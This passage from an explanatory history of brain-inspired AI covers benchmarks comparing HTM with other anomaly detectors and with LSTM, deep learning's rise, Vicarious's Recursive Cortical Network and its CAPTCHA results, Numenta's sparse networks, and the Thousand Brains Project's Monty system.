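A third measure, the AUC, avoids the choice of an alarm threshold. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous point a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Freeman and colleagues listed AUCs for each data set in an appendix. Averaging them over the 31 data sets with a result for HTM gives this ranking of the eight methods that could process them all:

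| Method | Average AUC |
| --- | --- |
| GLiM (a regression model that updates as data arrive) | 0.94 |
| Donut (a neural network) | 0.89 |
| Prophet (Facebook's forecasting tool) | 0.88 |
| Half-space trees | 0.86 |
| HTM | 0.84 |
| SARIMAX | 0.80 |
| Anomalous | 0.61 |
| Matrix profile | 0.58 |

The averages are rough, because several series appear twice, with and without their gaps filled, but they place HTM in the middle. It had the highest AUC on three data sets, all records of processor load on cloud servers, which is what Grok monitored. On IBM's closing share price it scored 0.08, far worse than chance, though most of the other methods also did poorly. The most telling comparison may be with the windowed Gaussian, which only checks how far each value lies from the recent average. On the 21 data sets that both could process, HTM averaged 0.83 and the windowed Gaussian 0.82.

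In the largest study, *Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, Schmidl, Wenig and Papenbrock (2022) evaluated 71 algorithms on 967 data sets. They ran HTM from Numenta's original code, according to the documentation of their toolkit, TimeEval. They found no overall winner. Methods that forecast the next values, as HTM does, did particularly well as a group, and so did methods that measure the distance between stretches of data. They did not single out HTM for good results, but they did single out others, including subsequence LOF, which looks for stretches unlike their nearest neighbours, and DeepAnT, a neural network that forecasts.

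Hawkins had forecast that cortical principles would lead to machines that other approaches could not match, but a regression model often did better than HTM on these tests. Neither study suggests that HTM is bad at detecting anomalies.

### HTM against LSTM

Numenta also compared HTM with LSTM, the leading neural network for sequences at the time. Cui and colleagues used both to forecast the number of taxi passengers in New York two and a half hours ahead, from counts taken every half hour. HTM learned from each count once, while the researchers retrained LSTM every week on up to 6,000 stored counts. The two had similar errors, and both did much better than ARIMA and two other kinds of neural network. The researchers had tuned LSTM by hand for the taxi data but kept HTM's settings from an earlier experiment on artificial sequences.

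They then altered the data from 1 April, cutting weekday morning traffic by 20% and raising late-evening traffic by 20%. Both systems immediately became less accurate. HTM recovered in about two weeks, but LSTM took much longer, since most of its stored data still came from before the change.

This is a practical advantage over networks that engineers retrain in batches. It is weaker evidence that HTM's cortical design was responsible, because Cui and colleagues' experiment on artificial sequences also included an LSTM that updated its weights after every input. When they swapped the endings of the sequences, this LSTM also recovered quickly, but unlike HTM it never became perfectly accurate. They did not report a result for this LSTM on the taxi data.

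In another test, each sequence had several possible endings. HTM learned to predict all of them, while LSTM did so with two endings but not with four. Cui and colleagues attributed this to the way they had encoded each symbol for LSTM, as a list of 25 numbers. The average of several such lists need not resemble any of them, so LSTM could not clearly represent several predictions at once. They noted that giving each symbol its own output would solve this if the number of symbols was small and known in advance.

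LSTM was better at learning rules. Researchers often test sequence learning with the Reber grammar, a small artificial grammar that generates strings of letters. After 500 strings, LSTM predicted with 100% accuracy and HTM with 98.4%. Cui and colleagues thought this small gap reflected a real difference, because HTM approximates a grammar by memorising examples and would need more examples to learn a grammar that allows sentences of any length.

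When random symbols replaced some elements of the sequences throughout training, HTM got about half of the endings right and LSTM did slightly better. When the noise began only after both had learned clean sequences, HTM again fell to about half, but LSTM did worse. Cui and colleagues still expected LSTM to be more robust to noise, because its gates can carry context past a wrong symbol.

The experiment's small scale limits what it shows about deep learning. The LSTM had 20 memory cells, while HTM had 65,536 simpler ones. This difference also makes one of HTM's apparent successes hard to interpret. HTM lost no accuracy when the researchers removed up to 30% of its cells, while the LSTM's accuracy fell rapidly, but each cell removed from the LSTM was a twentieth of its memory. The tests also didn't include speech or video, which Hawkins had expected cortical algorithms to master.

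## Deep learning after 2012, Vicarious and Numenta's change of course

While Numenta was turning HTM into products, other researchers made rapid progress in computer vision with the kind of network that Hawkins had ruled out. The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right category was not among a program's five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a deep network, later known as AlexNet, that had a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up, which did not use deep learning, had 26.2%.

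AlexNet had eight layers and about 60 million weights. The researchers trained it by back propagation on 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled, which took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. It had a hierarchy, one of Hawkins's three requirements for a brain-like model, but it did not meet the other two, because it processed only still images and its signals travelled in one direction when it was running. Many of the later gains came from larger networks, more data and more chips.

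The method did owe something to neuroscience. AlexNet applies the same small filters across the image and pools neighbouring results, so an object that shifts slightly produces nearly the same output. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) point out in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* that this scheme follows an old model of cells in the visual cortex, and that HTM used it too.

### What deep learning researchers thought of HTM

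Several leading researchers liked Hawkins's ideas better than his software. In The Register's *Meet the man building an AI that mimics our neocortex* (2014), Peter Norvig, Google's research director, called Hawkins's emphasis on how things unfold over time very important and said most deep learning still ignored it. Andrew Ng of Stanford said researchers in his field had not yet found a way of learning from sequences that satisfied them. Hinton credited Hawkins with great insights into what the brain must be computing, but called his algorithms "disappointing" so far.

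Yann LeCun, who had recently become head of AI research at Facebook, was blunter that May. Yuret (2014), in *Reddit AMA with Yann Lecun*, excerpted his answers to questions from the public. LeCun said Hawkins had "the right intuition and the right philosophy", and he agreed that future AI would be hierarchical and predict over time. But he thought that Hawkins and George had greatly underestimated the difficulty of making such ideas work, and that HTM had not come "anywhere close to state of the art on any serious task". He also asked whether its learning algorithm minimised any objective function. (It did not, as Cui and colleagues later acknowledged.)

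Hawkins had already answered the mathematical objection that spring. He told The Register that brains are "complex biological systems that were not designed by mathematical principles", and compared his critics to early computer theorists who wanted a proof that every algorithm would finish. This is a reasonable reply, since AlexNet did not owe its success to a proof either, but it does not answer LeCun's complaint about results. LeCun advised people to ask anyone claiming to have brain-like AI for their error rate on ImageNet. Hawkins rejected such tests because he believed vision research had gone wrong fifty years earlier by studying still images and ignoring movement. In September 2014, an interviewer still presented him as expecting to overtake deep learning (reposted in Climateer Investing, 2014).

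Hinton and Hawkins disagreed mainly about where to start. Hinton wanted to begin with methods that worked and add features of the brain when they improved the results. Hawkins thought this approach would never produce general intelligence, because the methods rested on an oversimplified neuron.

### Language models and prediction

Deep learning researchers later found a way of learning from sequences that worked very well. A large language model is a deep network that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. It gives every possible token a probability, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

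L = −Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to L, using natural logarithms, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the right answer. Yuret's excerpts show that LeCun already considered learning by prediction from sequences a promising area in 2014.

Recent language models seem to support Hawkins's claim that a system which learns to predict rich input will acquire a model of its world and use it to solve new problems. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which is enough for a gold medal. Newer models are considerably stronger. Language models can also control robots to some extent, although Hawkins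 had said in 2014 that deep learning would not lead to systems capable of behaviour. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model that uses camera images to plan a robot's task step by step, such as fetching a bag of crisps from a drawer, while other software carries out each movement.

Hawkins should not get too much credit for this. Developers also train their models with rewards, for example for correct answers, so prediction is not the only source of these abilities. The idea is also older than his book. Around 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon was measuring how well people could guess the next letter of an English text.

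In his recent work, Hawkins also uses "prediction" in a more specific sense, in which a brain predicts what it will sense as it moves and never stops learning. In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, which Hawkins co-wrote, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) object that AI developers start with language and then try to adapt their models to the physical world, whereas children learn about objects first. LeCun made a related point in early 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), saying that models which only predict the next token would not lead to superhuman intelligence, partly because they lack persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world. Results like those at the Olympiad make his claim harder to defend for mathematics, but they are weaker evidence about robots.

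The evidence seems to support Hawkins on prediction as a goal for learning, but not on the need for cortical mechanisms, since language models learn by backpropagation. He has not claimed that these models vindicate him. In a 2024 essay excerpted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2024), he wrote that brains work on "completely different principles" from deep learning and forecast that a brain-based approach would replace it as the central technology of AI.

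### Vicarious and the Recursive Cortical Network

Dileep George left Numenta in 2010 and founded Vicarious with the entrepreneur Scott Phoenix. According to The Register, George's split with Hawkins was amicable and happened because George preferred a more mathematical approach and Hawkins a more biological one. Vicarious kept Mountcastle's idea of a common cortical algorithm. In Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, Phoenix described the neocortex as one simple circuit repeated over and over, and said the company had built its software the same way.

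That software, the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), is a generative model. It describes how objects produce an image, and it recognises them by working backwards from the image. RCN represents an object's contours separately from its surfaces (the colours and textures between the contours). George and colleagues based this on the visual cortex, where some groups of cells respond mainly to edges and others to patches of surface. The separation helps with recognising objects whose appearance is unfamiliar, as when people recognise a rainbow-coloured banana the first time they see one because its shape hasn't changed.

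*A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* describes the contour model as a hierarchy with two kinds of layer. A feature, such as a corner, combines several parts. A pool offers a choice between variants of one part, such as the same line in slightly different positions. To draw an A, RCN starts with the feature for the whole letter, picks a variant of each part, and continues down to short pieces of edge. Strokes picked independently might not meet, so lateral connections between the pools favour choices that fit together. The surface model then fills in the image patch by patch. Neighbouring patches tend to look alike unless a contour separates them.

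To recognise an image x, RCN looks for the scene s, a particular arrangement of objects, that explains it best:

ŝ = argmax P(s)·P(x | s)

P(s) is the probability of the scene under the model, and P(x | s) is the probability that the scene would produce this image. There are too many scenes to try them all, so RCN passes messages up and down the hierarchy, much as George's first version of HTM did. The upward messages suggest candidates, and the downward messages test whether they fit together. For example, part of "un" can look like an "m". Once the u and the n account for all the strokes, RCN drops the m. It can also infer that part of an A is missing because a B is in front of it, as George told NPR in WGBH's *AI model fundamentally cracks CAPTCHAs, scientists say* (2017).

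No known efficient algorithm guarantees even an approximately correct answer in a network with as many loops as RCN. George and colleagues found that it helped to send the messages in an order modelled on the timing of signals in the visual cortex. This is one of the clearer cases in which borrowing a detail from the brain improved a working system.

Vicarious tested RCN on CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of letters that websites used to keep out bots. It announced its success in 2013, but critics wanted a peer-reviewed paper before they would believe it, according to Live Science's *Robot cracks captchas in minutes*. The paper, *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, appeared in *Science* in October 2017. Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do* and *This Machine Kills CAPTCHAs* reported these results for Google's reCAPTCHA:

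| Reader | Accuracy | Training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RCN | 66.6% | Five clean examples per character |
| Deep network | 89.9% | 2.3 million images |
| People | 87.4% | Not applicable |

RCN also solved between 57% and 64% of CAPTCHAs from three other providers. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve it 1% of the time. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that the deep network was more accurate on the style it had learned, but that its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers spaced the letters slightly further apart, while RCN still performed well. In a separate test on text in photographs, RCN outperformed deep networks while using about a three-hundredth as much training data.

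These results are impressive, but part of RCN's advantage came from what its designers had built in. For example, it did not have to learn that objects have continuous outlines. George called such built-in structure "scaffolding" and argued that evolution had given the brain something similar. This scaffolding suits letters very well, but photographs of everyday objects are harder. Brenden Lake of New York University, who was not involved, told Axios that RCN had captured important structure in the letters, but that far more people need object recognition than a program that solves CAPTCHAs. George said that much work remained before such systems could do what deep learning already did well.

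RCN had the feedback and hierarchy Hawkins asked for in 2004 but worked on still images, so after the split neither company's main published model met all three of his requirements.

Vicarious turned to robotics, where George hoped that learning from few examples would be especially useful. By 2022 it was selling complete robot systems for tasks too varied for ordinary automation and had raised about $250 million, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious*. That April, Alphabet's robotics software company Intrinsic bought Vicarious for an undisclosed price. Phoenix joined Intrinsic, while George and a small research team went to DeepMind, according to Intrinsic's *Mission momentum*. The American Bazaar reported that Intrinsic became part of Google in 2026.

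George has continued to work on the brain. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits*, published in 2025, maps RCN onto circuits in the cortex and thalamus, continuing work he and Hawkins began with the first version of HTM. His view of how to build AI has become more mixed. In 2020 George and colleagues still called deep learning "incredibly narrow" because each task needed its own data or its own long training. General-purpose language models have since made that criticism largely out of date. But George and his colleagues also expected the eventual solution to combine structured models like RCN with deep learning's gradient-based training.

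### Numenta's sparse networks

Numenta, meanwhile, began applying what it had learned from HTM to deep learning. Its researchers built deep networks in which most weights are zero and only the most active units in a layer pass on a signal, as in the spatial pooler. They still trained these networks by backpropagation. Such networks could need far less computation. If one weight in 20 and one input in 10 are nonzero, only one multiplication in 200 affects the result.

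Ordinary chips cannot easily skip the other 199. Numenta's Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad proposed a solution in *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (2021). They packed several sparse sets of weights into one dense block, choosing sets whose non-zero weights did not overlap. On reconfigurable chips called FPGAs, they measured up to 100 times the throughput of a conventional network. The measurements were Numenta's own, on a small network that recognised spoken commands, so a large language model might not speed up as much. Still, the result shows that an idea from the cortex can be useful within the technology that Hawkins expected it to replace.

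Numenta stopped developing its original HTM software but continued to maintain it. In 2023 it reused that software's name, NuPIC, for a commercial product that runs language models on ordinary processors. Hawkins continued his own research in the Thousand Brains Project, which became a separate non-profit in January 2025.

### How Monty learns objects

The project's system, Monty, takes its name from Vernon Mountcastle. Its main component is the learning module, which corresponds to a cortical column in Hawkins's newer theory. Unlike HTM, Monty does not simulate neurons. A learning module stores an object as a set of points in three-dimensional space, each with a location, the orientation of the surface there, and features such as colour.

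The sensor sees only a small patch of an object at a time. When it moves by v, the module updates its position on the object:

x(t) = x(t − 1) + R⁻¹·v(t)

R is the object's rotation, and R⁻¹ converts the movement into the object's own coordinates. During training, Monty receives the object's name and rotation and stores what it senses at each new location.

To recognise an object, Monty keeps a list of hypotheses, such as "on the handle of a mug that is lying on its side". After every movement, it calculates where the sensor should be under each hypothesis, compares the surface stored for that location with the one it senses, and adjusts the hypothesis's score. A mismatch in shape lowers the score but a mismatch in colour does not, so Monty can still recognise a mug in an unfamiliar colour. It stops when one hypothesis scores far enough above the others.

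It can also choose a movement that will distinguish between the leading candidates. If these are a mug and a soup can, it compares their stored models and moves the sensor to where they differ most, the mug's handle. Several modules with their own sensors can also pool their evidence, which reduces the number of movements with little change in accuracy.

### Monty against deep networks

Leadholm and colleagues, who first released their paper in July 2025, tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator:

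| Condition | Objects recognised |
| --- | --- |
| Rotations seen in training | 98.6% |
| With noise added to the sensor data | 95.1% |
| New rotations | 93.0% |
| New rotations and noise | 88.1% |
| New rotations and noise, with everything blue | 73.1% |

The researchers then compared Monty with vision transformers, deep networks that process the whole image at once. After a single view of each object, Monty recognised about 50% of the objects from new angles, while a transformer trained from scratch managed about 30%. A transformer pre-trained on 14 million images matched Monty at naming objects but was much worse at working out their rotation. When they taught the objects one at a time, Monty forgot little, whereas the transformer largely overwrote what it had learned. Monty's training needed about 528 million times fewer calculations than the pre-trained transformer's.

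That last figure is the least informative, because it includes pre-training on more than 21,000 categories and the resulting network can serve many purposes, while Monty knew 77 objects. The comparison on small amounts of data is more interesting, but Monty was not tested against the best available methods. Leadholm and colleagues did not let the transformers train on altered copies of the images, a common remedy for small data sets, because they wanted both systems to learn from the same data. They also reported no score for earlier robotics methods that recognise objects by tracking a position on them, though they named one as the closest to their own. Monty also began with the geometry of three-dimensional space built in. As with RCN, this makes learning fast on problems that fit the assumption, and it is unclear how far the advantage extends. In Hawkins's theory, the brain stores abstract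 ideas such as mathematics in the same kind of coordinate system, but the paper's experiments covered only solid objects.

The researchers did not claim that Monty was better than all other learning systems. They had not yet tested it on objects that move, on learning without labels, on actions that change the world, or with a hierarchy of modules. They now argue that much of the cortex's processing relies on a very shallow hierarchy. This is a change from 2004, when Hawkins made hierarchy a requirement.

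According to the Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025), by the end of 2025 the team had also worked on ultrasound, held a robot hackathon, and begun to model how objects behave and how they are made up of parts. In the project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025), Hawkins set out plans for 2026 to expand the community of outside developers, turn Monty into a platform that others can build on, and add capabilities.
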